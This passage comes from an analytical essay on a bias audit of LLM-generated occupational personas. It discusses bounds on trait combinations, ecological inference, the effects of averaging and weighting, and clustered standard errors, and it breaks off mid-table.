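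Gadhia and colleagues also found that the forecast depends on details of the request. Mentioning a university degree doubled the odds that the persona was a woman. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, reduced them. The occupation still mattered most. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds for a secretary were about eight times as high, and those for a carpenter were less than a hundredth as high. The share for plain "engineer" may therefore not apply when a designer asks for "an engineer with a degree".

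None of the three studies repeats the 41 occupations, so they cannot supply an up-to-date share for, say, Gemini's cooks.

### Two traits at once

Predicting a combination of traits, such as being Hispanic and a woman, requires more than the share of each trait. For one occupation, let p be the share of women among a model's personas, q the share of Hispanic personas, and r the share of Hispanic women. Anyone with the personas can calculate r, but a reader who has only the published shares can still put bounds on it.

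Hispanic women are part of the women and part of the Hispanic personas, so r is at most the smaller of p and q. Adding p and q counts the Hispanic women twice, which means that the share of personas who are women, Hispanic or both is p + q – r. This share cannot exceed 1, so r is at least p + q – 1. It cannot be negative either. Together, these limits give:

max(0, p + q – 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q)

The sociologists Duncan and Davis introduced these bounds into research on group data in 1953. *Information in Ecological Inference* (King, Rosen and Tanner, 2004) describes them as a 100 percent confidence interval because they are certain to hold if the data are correct.

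Gemini's housekeepers are 99.9 percent Hispanic, so the share who are women almost determines the share who are Hispanic women. If 90 percent were women (an invented figure), between 89.9 and 90 percent would be Hispanic women. For real doctors, the possible range is much wider. Women make up 46 percent of them. If 20 percent were Asian (also an invented figure), Asian women could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of doctors, because anywhere from none to all of the Asian doctors could be women.

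The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of the four numbers p, 1 – p, q and 1 – q, so one lopsided trait is enough to make the bounds tight. In a typical occupation, 99 percent of GPT-4's personas have the same gender, so the bounds on any combination of gender with another trait are at most one percentage point apart. Real occupations are more mixed, and their bounds are usually wider.

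A reader may instead want the share of Hispanic personas who are women, which is r divided by q. The bounds on such a rate can be tight for one group and useless for another. King and colleagues describe an election precinct where 88 percent of adults are Black and 19 percent of all adults vote. Black turnout must be between about 7 and 21 percent, but white turnout could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Likewise, Gemini's few non-Hispanic housekeepers could all be women or all be men without visibly changing the share of women among its housekeepers.

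Calculating the bounds for each occupation before combining them can also narrow the result. If two occupations have equally many personas, one consisting entirely of Hispanic women and the other entirely of Asian men, the bounds for each occupation show that exactly half of all the personas are Hispanic women. From the combined shares alone (half women and half Hispanic), we could conclude only that between 0 and 50 percent are Hispanic women.

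Combinations of traits can show large differences that are small for each trait alone. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, the social class GPT-5 gave its personas was only moderately related to gender (a score of 0.40) and to sexual orientation (0.42). Yet GPT-5 and several other models often made bisexual men lower class, while they spread gay and heterosexual men more evenly across the classes. A user who received a bisexual man from one of these models could not have predicted his likely class from the separate figures for men and for bisexual people.

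### Estimating the combinations from totals

The BLS tables for real workers don't give figures for combined groups such as Black women, and voting researchers have long faced a similar gap. They know each precinct's racial makeup and turnout, but not how each group voted, because the ballot is secret. American courts need that information to apply the Voting Rights Act, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate it.

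Most of these methods start from an equation that is true of every precinct:

T = X · b + (1 – X) · w

T is the turnout and X is the Black share of adults, and both are known. The unknowns are b, the turnout of Black adults, and w, the turnout of everyone else. To apply the equation to occupations, let T be the Black share of an occupation's workers, X the share of those workers who are women, b the Black share of the women and w the Black share of the men. Each occupation has one equation and two unknowns.

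Also in 1953, Leo Goodman published a method that uses the differences between precincts. He fitted a straight line to T and X across all of them. The line's height at X = 1, an imaginary precinct with only Black adults, estimates b, and its height at X = 0 estimates w. The line through the invented clerks and pilots in the previous section worked the same way.

Goodman's regression requires b and w to be unrelated to X, the condition that failed in Palermo. If the Black share among women is higher in jobs where women predominate, for instance, the estimate will be wrong. It can even be an impossible number, such as the –20 percent turnout among African Americans that King (1997) mentions in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*.

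King, a political scientist, combined Goodman's approach with the bounds. The equation for a precinct allows many pairs of b and w, which form a line on a graph. For the precinct that is 88 percent Black, the line is w = 1.58 − 7.33b. The basic version of King's method assumes that the true pairs for all the precincts form a single cluster, and it uses the cluster to estimate where each precinct falls on its line. It also assumes that precincts with a given makeup do not influence one another's turnout. The most important assumption is again that b and w are unrelated to X.

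King said the method works in practice, though not accurately in every case. Critics tested it on data with known answers and found that some estimates were far from the truth and that its diagnostic checks did not reliably detect these errors. King (1999) replied to one such review, by Freedman and colleagues, in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, saying that it raised interesting issues but also contained misrepresentations.

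Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, support the critics on the main point by showing that King's basic model needs the same strong assumption as Goodman's regression. Keeping every estimate within the bounds rules out absurd results and often improves accuracy in small datasets, but it does not remove the bias that arises when b or w depends on X.

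The 1968 Wallace vote shows how unpredictable this bias is. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents, although a survey found that only 0.3 percent of Black voters in the former Confederate states supported him. In South Carolina, he did worse in such counties. The same method would therefore have been badly wrong in North Carolina but right in South Carolina.

A researcher can relax the assumption by accounting for other features of each place, such as income. Then b and w only have to be unrelated to X among places that are alike in those features. But if the features explain nearly all the differences in X, too little variation remains for an estimate. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the methods on election data where they knew how people had voted. Accounting for these features sometimes helped, but all the methods tended to exaggerate the differences between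 racial groups.

Outliers would be a particular danger in a regression over only 41 occupations. In a simulation with 20 precincts, Kuriwaki and McCartan got an almost perfect estimate from Goodman's regression. When they added one very unusual precinct, the estimate was off by more than 40 percentage points. Housekeepers could have a similar effect on the occupation regression.

More sophisticated models can't recover information that the totals don't contain. Elff, Gschwend and Johnston point out in *Ignoramus, Ignorabimus?* that a model in which race and turnout are unrelated can fit each district's totals perfectly, and so can infinitely many models in which they are related. Because the totals can't be used to tell which model is true, Elff and colleagues propose wider intervals that allow for wrong assumptions. In a test on New Zealand's 1996 election, their 95 percent intervals for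 the share of voters who split their votes between parties contained the true value in 95.5 percent of districts.

Researchers can avoid these problems for the audit's benchmark. The Current Population Survey records each respondent's sex, race, Hispanic origin and occupation, and the Census Bureau publishes the anonymized individual responses. Anyone can use the survey's weights to estimate what percentage of bus drivers are Black women. Some combinations will have few respondents in a small occupation, so an analyst may have to pool several years of data.

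### Would the labor market's rates have changed the label?

Someone who gets a Hispanic housekeeper persona from Gemini might ask whether she would still have been Hispanic if the model had followed the labor statistics. The cause of a single outcome like this can't be read directly from group figures. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) gives a medical example. The average effect of a herbicide can show that it causes cancer in a population, but not how likely it is that the herbicide, rather than smoking or another chemical, caused a specific patient's cancer.

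The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity. Among cases where the suspected cause and the outcome both occurred, it is the proportion in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, showed how to calculate bounds on it from experimental and observational data. Neither they nor van der Linden and colleagues apply it to personas, so the calculation below is new. It uses the audit's published shares and has a weakness that the medical case lacks.

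Let m be the model's share for a label and s the benchmark share. Imagine that every request has two possible results, the persona that the model returns and the one that would have come from drawing labels at the benchmark rate. The first has the label with probability m, and the second lacks it with probability 1 – s. The Duncan–Davis bounds limit how often both happen, which is at least m – s (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of m and 1 – s. Only personas that actually received the label matter, so the last step is to divide by m:

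max(0, (m – s) / m) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 – s) / m)

The Tian–Pearl bounds take this form when the suspected cause is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. That condition holds here because all requests for an occupation are identical.

| Persona from Gemini | Model's share | Benchmark share | Probability that the label would have been different |
|---|---|---|---|
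| Hispanic housekeeper | 0.999 | about 0.52 | about 0.48 |
| Woman software developer | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.76 to 0.94 |

Of 1,000 housekeepers from Gemini, 999 are Hispanic, and about 480 of these would not have been Hispanic at the benchmark rate. Nobody can identify which ones, because all 999 came from the same request. In a thesis on these probabilities, Mueller (2021) notes that their bounds are often too loose to be informative. For housekeepers, the upper and lower bounds nearly coincide because Gemini makes almost all of them Hispanic.

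The weakness is the phrase "would have been", because a persona does not exist before the model writes it. We can ask how a patient would have fared without exposure to a herbicide because the patient existed before the exposure. If Elena Torres, the invented nurse from the first section, had not been Hispanic, she would probably have had another name and another childhood, and it is hard to see how she would still have been Elena. It makes more sense to ask whether the same request would have returned a persona without the label.

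Even then, the answer depends on how the two results are linked. Suppose a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each software developer. It imitates Gemini by writing a woman whenever the number is below 0.85, and the labor market by writing a woman whenever the same number is below 0.20. Out of 100 evenly spread numbers, 85 give a woman under Gemini's rule, and 65 of those give a man under the labor market's rule. The probability of necessity is therefore 65/85, or 76 percent.

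The program could just as well imitate the labor market by writing a woman whenever the number is above 0.80, which also produces 20 percent women. Only the numbers between 0.80 and 0.85 would then give a woman both times, so 80 of Gemini's 85 women, or 94 percent, would have been men. The two versions have identical shares but give the two ends of the range in the table. Data on the shares could not show which version is right, because the labor statistics give a rate but no procedure for applying it to a request.

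In practice, a developer who wanted to match the labor statistics might have a program draw the gender at random and then tell the model to write a profile to fit. The draw would not depend on the gender Gemini would have chosen. If women were 20 percent of the occupation, any persona Gemini would have made a woman would have an 80 percent chance of being drawn as a man. That chance would be the same even if Gemini already wrote exactly 20 percent women, so it would not measure Gemini's distortion.

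OLMo 3 allows a more concrete comparison because both its base and final versions exist. In an occupation where the base version makes 50 percent of the characters women and the final version makes 76 percent women, between 34 and 66 percent of the final version's women would have been men in the base version. Having both versions doesn't narrow this range, because they make separate random choices.

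For Gemini's housekeepers, the link between the two results hardly matters, and the figure of 48 percent is stable in that respect. It still depends on the choice of benchmark. Zheng and colleagues argue that workforce figures are a suitable target only for somebody who has a reason to reproduce the workforce, for example in a labor-market simulation. For an ordinary request to invent a person in a certain role and country, they prefer the makeup of the country's residents. Applying the same formula to their American CEOs shows how much the choice can matter:

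| Benchmark | Share of women in it | If 77% of a model's CEOs are women | If 100% are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chief executives | 33.0% | 0.57 to 0.87 | 0.67 |
| US residents | 49.8% | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.50 |

The character is the same in both rows. Zheng and colleagues hold that "no single generation is an error", because an invented character has no true identity for the model to get wrong. A probability of 0.67 therefore means that two thirds of a model's women CEOs would have been men under a rule that reproduces the present makeup of American chief executives, not that each has a 67 percent chance of being a mistake. A user may have no reason to want that rule.

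## What averaging over 41 occupations hides

A good guess about one persona starts from the share for its occupation, but the audit's headline figures combine all 41 occupations. To get from 164 gaps to "+17 for Hispanic workers", van der Linden and colleagues had to decide how much weight to give each gap and whether gaps in opposite directions should offset each other. Other reasonable decisions would have produced different numbers from the same personas.

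### How the average weights its gaps

For one group, such as Asian workers, the average gap is

average gap = 1/4 · Σₘ [ 1/41 · Σₒ (pₘₒ – bₒ) ]

Here pₘₒ is the group's share of model m's personas for occupation o, and bₒ is the group's benchmark share for that occupation. The inner sum gives one model's average over the occupations, and the outer sum averages the four models.

The benchmark is the same for every model, so the formula reduces to a subtraction:

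average gap = mean occupation share – mean benchmark share

The average gap doesn't depend on which occupation has which share. Suppose there were only two occupations, and women made up 90 percent of real nurses and 10 percent of real truck drivers. If women made up 10 percent of a model's nurses and 90 percent of its truck drivers, its average gap would be zero, the same as for a model that got both shares right.

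The average gives each of the 41 occupations the same weight. An occupation with 50,000 workers, the audit's minimum, therefore counts as much as chief executives, who numbered 1,325,000 in 2023 according to Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Occupation*.

Every model also has the same weight. DeepSeek wrote 1,000 personas per occupation and the others wrote 10,000, but the formula averages shares, so DeepSeek makes up a quarter of the average. Pooling the personas would reduce its weight to 1/31, or about 3 percent. Neither weighting reflects how much people use each model. In the October 2025 version of the audit, van der Linden and colleagues cite US market shares of 60.4 percent for OpenAI's chatbot, 13.5 percent for Google's and 0.4 percent for DeepSeek's.

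### Cancellation

The gaps in the formula keep their signs, so positive and negative ones offset each other. Here are four invented occupations and one invented model:

| Occupation | Workers | Women, real | Women, model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000,000 | 20% | 0% | –20 |
| B | 500,000 | 80% | 100% | +20 |
| C | 400,000 | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| D | 100,000 | 60% | 20% | –40 |

The average gap is 0 points, although the model is wrong by at least 20 points in every occupation. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 30 points. The employment-weighted mean is –9.5 points because most workers are in occupation A.

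These figures suit different purposes. The employment-weighted mean is the gap in a set of personas with the same mix of jobs as the real workforce, so it suits someone simulating a labor market. The mean absolute gap measures how far a model typically is from the benchmark in an occupation, but not in which direction. The equally weighted average is the expected gap for an occupation picked at random from the list. A company that runs a persona tool might prefer to weight occupations by how often its customers request them.

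Van der Linden and colleagues summarize the audit with the signed average. They plot the gaps by occupation without tabulating them, so exact values for the other two means require the raw personas. But the published averages put limits on the mean absolute gap.

Let P be the total of all positive gaps divided by 164, and N the total size of all negative gaps divided by 164. The signed average is P – N and the mean absolute gap is P + N. For Asian workers P – N is 12, so the mean absolute gap is 12 + 2N. A model's share of Asian workers can't fall below zero, so a negative gap can't be larger than the benchmark share, and N is at most the average benchmark share.

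Asian workers made up 6.6 percent of all employed Americans in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. If their average share over the 41 occupations is similar, the mean absolute gap for Asian workers is between 12 and about 25 points. The same reasoning gives a gap of 9 to about 16 points for Black workers (12.3 percent of the employed). For White workers (77.5 percent), it gives 31 to 76 points, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

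Averaging over many tasks is known to hide differences between AI models, because a lead on one task can cancel a deficit on another. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another in 15 African languages. Two of them almost tied overall, with 54.5 and 52.3 percent correct. But the first led by 22 points in Igbo and trailed by 14.5 in Amharic, and in six languages the difference exceeded ten points. Someone who chose between the two for Amharic based on the overall score would pick the weaker model.

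### Shift and slope

Part of what the average loses comes back in the audit's regressions. The fitted curve has the form

ln(p / (1 – p)) = α + β · (b – b̃)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the fitted share p between 0 and 100 percent. On the right, b is the benchmark share in an occupation and b̃ is the median of the group's 41 benchmark shares. When b equals b̃, the last term is zero and α alone determines the fitted share.

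For women in all four models together, the October 2025 version gives α = –0.85, which corresponds to a fitted share of 30 percent. The median benchmark share is 36 percent, so the shift at the median occupation is about –6 points. This shift comes from a curve fitted to all the occupations, so the gap in the occupation that has the median share may be quite different.

The coefficient β measures how fast the model's share rises with the benchmark share. Van der Linden and colleagues convert it into a slope deviation, which is 0 if the model's share rises by one point for every point in the benchmark. A positive deviation means the model exaggerates the differences between occupations, and a negative one means it reduces them. The model that swapped nurses and truck drivers would have an average gap of zero, but the error would show clearly in its slope.

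The approach comes from an audit of image search, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) wanted to separate two distortions: a general shortage of women and an exaggeration of each occupation's existing gender imbalance. They found slight versions of both in Google's results.

For some groups the shift agrees with the average gap, and for others it doesn't:

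| Group | Average gap | Shift, all models together | Shifts of the separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | –31 | –32.1 | –44.3 to –17.7 |
| Black | –9 | –10.8 | –11.1 to –10.6 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | –0.5 to +12.5 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | –4.1 to +12.6 |
| Women | modestly positive | –6.1 | –7.6 to +10.7 |

The October 2025 version makes the disagreements harder to notice because it uses "on average" for both kinds of figure. It reports that Asian workers are overrepresented on average across the models, and later, referring to the shift, that only Gemini overrepresents them on average.

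### Asian workers above the average and below the median

Both statements about Asian workers can be true. At the median occupation, GPT-4 falls short of the benchmark by 2.8 points, DeepSeek by 3.7 and Mistral by 4.1, while Gemini exceeds it by 12.6.

The shortfalls look small only because the benchmark share is itself small. The published coefficients imply a median share of about 4.4 percent, so no model could fall short by more than 4.4 points there. Mistral's shortfall of 4.1 points means that Asian workers have almost disappeared from the median occupation. The audit's coding scheme classes a shift of that size as moderate, because only shifts of more than ten points count as "strong".

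The share of Asian workers can exceed the benchmark by far more than it can fall below it. Mistral exceeds the benchmark for Asian biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek exceeds it for Asian librarians by 82. The biologists alone add 87/41, or 2.1 points, to Mistral's average gap. A model could underrepresent Asian workers by 4 points in 33 of the 41 occupations, overrepresent them by 78 points in the other eight, and still have an average gap of +12.

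The fitted curves have this lopsided shape. These are the Asian shares that the published coefficients imply for occupations with different benchmark shares:

| Model | Benchmark 4.4% | Benchmark 10% | Benchmark 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.6% | 7% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 0.6% | 5% | 69% |
| Mistral | 0.3% | 3% | 66% |
| Gemini | 17% | 27% | 51% |

In three of the models, Asian workers are scarce until their real share of an occupation is fairly large, and then they quickly become the majority. Gemini adds them in nearly every occupation. An average of +12 for all four models describes neither pattern. With Mistral, a user who wants an Asian bus driver would have a very different experience from one who wants an Asian biologist.

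DeepSeek's near-zero shift for Hispanic workers (–0.5) also hides large departures from the labor statistics. DeepSeek exceeds the benchmark by 80 points for customer service representatives, 79 for chefs and about 48 for housekeepers. Those three occupations contribute about five points to its average gap.

The shift has its own weakness, because it depends on how the researchers fit the curve. They used an ordinary regression, a trimmed regression that leaves out the occupations with the highest and lowest benchmark shares, and a robust regression that reduces the influence of unusual occupations. The figures above come from the robust regression. The FAccT version also gives the intercepts from the ordinary regression. If these refer to the same median, they convert to shifts of about +5.5 for DeepSeek and +2.4 for Mistral, whereas both models' shifts were negative in the robust regression.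 The finding that three of the four models fall below the benchmark for Asian workers therefore holds only in the researchers' preferred specification.

Both regressions are defensible. Reducing the influence of unusual occupations makes sense if the goal is to describe a typical occupation. But Mistral's biologists are not a measurement error, and they may be the most interesting result in the dataset for someone studying stereotypes.

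### The conflicting figures for women

For women, the conflict has two parts. One of them is the familiar difference between an average and a reading at the median. Both are calculated from the same gaps, but the curve for gender is S-shaped, so the gap changes sign along it. For all four models together, the published coefficients imply:

| Women among real workers | Women among personas, fitted | Gap |
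|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | –9 |
| 36% (median) | 30% | –6 |
| 50% | 73% | +23 |
| 80% | 99% | +19 |

The curve crosses the benchmark at about 39 percent, just above the median, so the average gap can be positive while the shift at the median is negative. The reported result therefore depends heavily on the choice of the median. Kay and colleagues reported theirs for an occupation that is half women, where they expected women to make up about 45 percent of the search results. If van der Linden and colleagues had read their curve at the same point, they would have reported +23 instead of –6.

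They chose the median to avoid extrapolating to shares that few occupations have. This matters for Asian workers, who make up far less than half of most occupations. But for women, the headline figure comes from a steep part of the curve, where moving the reference point by three percentage points removes the shortfall.

The shift for all models combined also conflicts with the shifts for the individual models, which are +10.7 for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek, +6.9 for Mistral and –7.6 for Gemini. The mean of these four is +4.8, but the combined shift is –6.1. All five figures are shifts at the median occupation, so the difference between an average and a median can't explain the discrepancy.

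Eleven points is a large discrepancy, even though a curve fitted to four models at once need not pass through the average of their four curves. The combined intercept, –0.85, is close to Gemini's –0.93 and far from the other three, which range from –0.13 to –0.29. These coefficients don't explain why, but the analysis scripts in the project's repository could show how the researchers combined the models and how much weight each occupation received.

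The choice of fitting method can change these numbers by that much. Gemini's shift for women is –7.6 in the robust regression but about +1.4 in the ordinary one, again assuming the same median. Gemini's robust curve implies that an occupation with 15 percent women in reality should have about 9 percent among the personas. Engineering is such an occupation, but 78 percent of Gemini's engineer personas are women. A fit that passes so far below engineers may describe many other occupations well, but it is a poor basis for saying that Gemini underrepresents women. The figure of –6.1 is also not typical of the four models, since three of them have shifts in the opposite direction.

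### Reading the slopes

A low slope can result from two very different patterns. If a model made 11 percent of the workers in every occupation Black, its slope would be zero because its share would not rise with the benchmark. The slope would also be zero if the model never wrote a Black worker.

The slope deviations for Black workers range from –0.85 to –1.00, where –1.00 means a flat line. By the audit's definitions, this counts as stereotype reduction, but the lines lie close to zero. The median benchmark share is about 11.1 percent and the shifts are between –10.6 and –11.1, so the fitted share is about 0.5 percent or less in every model. Van der Linden and colleagues call the result near-erasure and warn against reading it as balance.

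The models' shifts for Black workers differ by only half a point, while their shifts for White workers differ by 27 points. The models may have reached similar figures for Black workers for different reasons, since none of them could go much lower.

Even a flat slope does not hold across the whole range. GPT-4's coefficients imply a Black share of 3 percent in an occupation where 20 percent of real workers are Black, but 45 percent where 30 percent are. This is consistent with GPT-4's Black bus driver and security guard personas. The published slope deviation seems to describe the rise across most of the benchmark shares, and it largely misses this jump at the high end.

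Slope deviations are not comparable between groups because the groups' real shares cover different ranges. Women's real shares cover most of the scale. If they run from 5 to 90 percent in a set of occupations and a model's shares run from 0 to 100 percent, the model's average slope is 100/85, or about 1.18. The deviation is only +0.18, even though the jobs at the two ends have become entirely male or entirely female. Asian workers' real shares cover a much narrower range, which leaves room for deviations as large as DeepSeek's +2.80.

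The audit reports deviations of +0.17 to +0.19 for women in GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral and labels them small. But they are close to the largest value possible on the scale in this example, so they are not evidence that the models exaggerate gender stereotypes less than racial ones.

### Pooling and regrouping

A total can do worse than hide a difference. In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds in every subgroup reverses when somebody combines the subgroups. This can happen to personas when models write different mixes of jobs:

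| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women among nurses | 20 of 20 (100%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Women among truck drivers | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Women among all personas | 28 of 100 (28%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Model A writes a higher share of women in both jobs, but Model B writes a higher share overall because most of its personas are nurses. An audit that lets the models choose the occupations, as *When LLMs Imagine People* does, must check for this reversal. It can't occur when the 41-occupation audit compares average gaps, because each occupation has the same weight for every model. A model that writes a higher share of women than another in all 41 occupations must also have the higher average.

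The figures for women in the previous table of shifts are not a clear example of the paradox. Three models have positive shifts and the total is negative, but Gemini's shift is also negative, and the total lies within the range of the four models' shifts.

Pooling can also distort a relation without reversing it. Ogunade examined whether measurements of a model's internal activity indicate how hard a question is. For one measurement, pooling the 15 languages made the correlation almost five times as strong as it was within languages, because the languages differed so much from one another. For another, pooling hid a relation that existed within languages. A regression that pools the personas of all occupations, such as one of salary on ethnicity, would carry the same risk.

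The boundaries between groups also matter. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem when a result depends on how someone divides a map into areas. In a classic example, Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy rose when he merged the 48 states into nine divisions. Someone also has to decide how to divide jobs into occupations.

The audit counts nurses and nurse practitioners as separate occupations. Mistral exceeds the benchmark for Hispanic workers by 90 points in one and 92 in the other, which together add 4.4 points to its average over the 41 occupations. If that average were +17 and the auditors had combined the two into one occupation with a gap of +91, the average over the resulting 40 occupations would be about +15. The personas would be the same, and either classification would be defensible.

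Merging many occupations would have a larger effect. If an auditor combined engineers and nurses into "professionals", a surplus of women in one could offset a shortage in the other before the auditor calculated the gap. Merging never increases the mean absolute gap if the merged category gives its parts the same weights as the mean did. A model therefore tends to look better on that measure when the categories are broader.

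### Where the 41 occupations came from

The audit's list is based on one chosen to suit image search. Kay and colleagues began with the 535 occupations in the labor statistics and kept 96, after dropping those that combined several jobs, had no obvious search term or usually went by gendered names, such as "tailor" and "seamstress".

They then downloaded the top 100 Google images for each search term and paid online workers to label the gender of the people in them. More occupations dropped out at this stage:

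- Firefighters, because many of the pictures were dark silhouettes and the labelers could not agree on the gender.
- Hairdressers, because the pictures also included customers.
- Dishwashers, because the search mostly returned machines.
- Bakers, partly because it returned people with the surname Baker.

The final list had 45 occupations. The problems with pictures wouldn't prevent a language model from writing a profile of a hairdresser or a firefighter. A team designing a persona audit from scratch could include them all, as well as jobs whose names are awkward search terms.

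Kay and colleagues checked whether the filtering had distorted their list. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of women and of Asian, Black and Hispanic workers in the 45 occupations with those in all 535. The test measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, for example in the proportion of occupations that are at most 10 percent Hispanic. The largest difference was 14 percentage points, for Hispanic workers, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

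The comparison of 45 occupations with 535 is reassuring about large distortions but not about smaller ones, because under the usual approximation a difference must reach about 21 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. The audit also uses a slightly different list, with several occupations renamed or replaced to fit the 2023 categories.

A more basic limitation is that the test concerned real workers, so a list can match the makeup of the labor market perfectly and still contain an unusual number of jobs that a model stereotypes. Two occupations may both be 8 percent Asian, while a model's personas are 95 percent Asian in one and 1 percent Asian in the other. Replacing one occupation with the other would leave the benchmark unchanged but shift the model's average gap by 94/41, or 2.3 points.

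Nobody can tell from the 41 occupations alone how the models treat the several hundred others. The average gap is exact for these 41, apart from the small sampling error in each share. When it is used as an estimate for all American occupations, its uncertainty depends far more on how many occupations the researchers tested than on how many personas they generated.

### What averages do well

Still, an average over many occupations can give evidence of a broad pattern that no single occupation can. The +48 points for Hispanic housekeepers could be peculiar to that job, but one job could not produce the average of –31 for White workers, because no gap can exceed 100 points. The 164 gaps for White workers add up to about –5,084, so at least 51 of them must be negative. The actual number must be higher, since few of the gaps are close to –100. The shift for White workers at the median occupation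 is also negative in all four models. This is good evidence of a broad pattern, although part of its size may arise because the labor survey counts many Hispanic workers as White too, while the models rarely give a persona both labels.

By the same calculation, the average of +12 for Asian workers requires only about 20 positive gaps out of 164. It is therefore much weaker evidence of a general tendency, even before considering the medians.

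Averages also matter because people form impressions from many examples. When Kay and colleagues altered the proportions of men and women in image search results, participants' estimates of how many women worked in an occupation changed by about 7 percent on average. The effect was small, and the participants saw pictures, not written profiles. But it is a reason to care about a persistent imbalance even when each image or persona would be unobjectionable by itself.

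Comparing models may be the best use of an average. When an auditor subtracts one model's average gap from another's, the benchmark cancels out, leaving only the difference between the models' mean occupation shares. People who disagree about whether labor statistics are the right standard can therefore still agree on which model writes more Hispanic workers over the 41 occupations, and by how much. A design team could use that comparison to choose a model, then look up the occupations it needs.

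## How many independent observations the audit contains

GPT-4, Gemini and Mistral each generated 410,000 personas for the audit, 10,000 for each of the 41 occupations. But after the first 1,000 of Gemini's housekeepers, another 9,000 add little information about housekeepers and none about librarians.

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one observation, and the right unit depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, accepts that repeated answers to one prompt in fresh contexts may be independent draws from the model's output for that prompt. Each persona is therefore one observation for a claim about Gemini's housekeepers. The paper warns against treating such answers like independent human participants, because they all come from the same parameters and training history. That mistake makes the sample look larger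 than it is and the confidence intervals too narrow.

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for a similar mistake, in which repeated measurements of one unit are counted as if they were separate units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites him to support averaging the answers to each question before calculating standard errors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies a similar rule to groups of texts generated from the same prompt. Counting each text separately would have inflated one of the paper's effective sample sizes more than a hundredfold.

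### What 410,000 personas are worth

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a correction for samples that come in clusters, such as interviews with several residents of each village. With occupations as the clusters, it is

effective sample size = N / (1 + (n – 1) · ρ)

N is the number of personas, and n is the number per occupation. The intraclass correlation ρ (rho) is the proportion of a label's variance that lies between occupations, which equals the square of η in Robinson's equation.

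Suppose ρ is 0.8, a value chosen for illustration. With N = 410,000 and n = 10,000, the denominator is 1 + 9,999 × 0.8, or about 8,000, and the effective sample size is about 51. Other numbers of personas per occupation give almost the same result:

| Personas per occupation | All personas | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 |
| 10 | 410 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 41,000 | 51 |
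| 10,000 | 410,000 | 51 |

DeepSeek's 41,000 personas therefore estimate the average share of women across occupations in general as precisely as GPT-4's 410,000. The effective sample size can't exceed 41/ρ, however many personas a model writes.

The audit doesn't report ρ, but modal generation should make it high, and the published entropies set a minimum for gender. If women have share p in an occupation, the variance of the label there is p(1 – p), which is at most a quarter of the entropy. Mean gender entropy is 0.15 in Mistral and 0.45 in Gemini, so the average variance within occupations is at most about 0.04 and 0.11. If about half of each model's personas are women, the total variance is about 0.25, so ρ is at least 0.85 for Mistral and 0.55 for Gemini, and the effective sample size is at most about 48 and 75.

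*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well Kish's formula predicts the precision of language model tests. Many math problems in one benchmark are variants of the same template, with different names and numbers. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for these problems. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

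Clustering can be weaker than this. When Qiu grouped programming tasks by software project, ρ was only 0.037. Qiu also cautions that the formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. A high ρ for personas means that gender depends heavily on occupation, which could be true of a model that perfectly reproduced a very segregated labor market.

### Standard errors that differ by a factor of 40

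A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if somebody repeated the study. Its size depends on what the calculation assumes would be different the next time. For women in GPT-4, the audit's three fits give:

| Fit | Intercept | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | –0.137 | 0.226 | 0.545 |
| Trimmed | –0.134 | 0.233 | 0.565 |
| Robust | –0.132 | 0.006 | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁹ |

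The intercepts are almost identical, but the standard error of the robust fit is nearly 40 times smaller than that of the other two. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a reduction this large would normally take about 1,400 times as much data. All three fits use the same personas, and the trimmed one leaves out only a few occupations.

The robust fit gives unusual occupations less influence, which could lower the standard error somewhat, but hardly by a factor of 40. A more likely explanation is that it counts every persona as an independent observation. Robust regression differs from "cluster-robust" standard errors, which allow for the resemblance between members of a cluster.

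We can test this explanation with DeepSeek, which generated a tenth as many personas as the other models for the same occupations. Its standard errors should be about √10, or 3.2, times as large as the other models' if personas are the unit, and similar if occupations are.

| Standard error of the intercept | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary fit | 0.226 | 0.247 | 0.336 | 0.342 |
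| Women, robust fit | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| White, ordinary fit | 0.202 | 0.159 | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| White, robust fit | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
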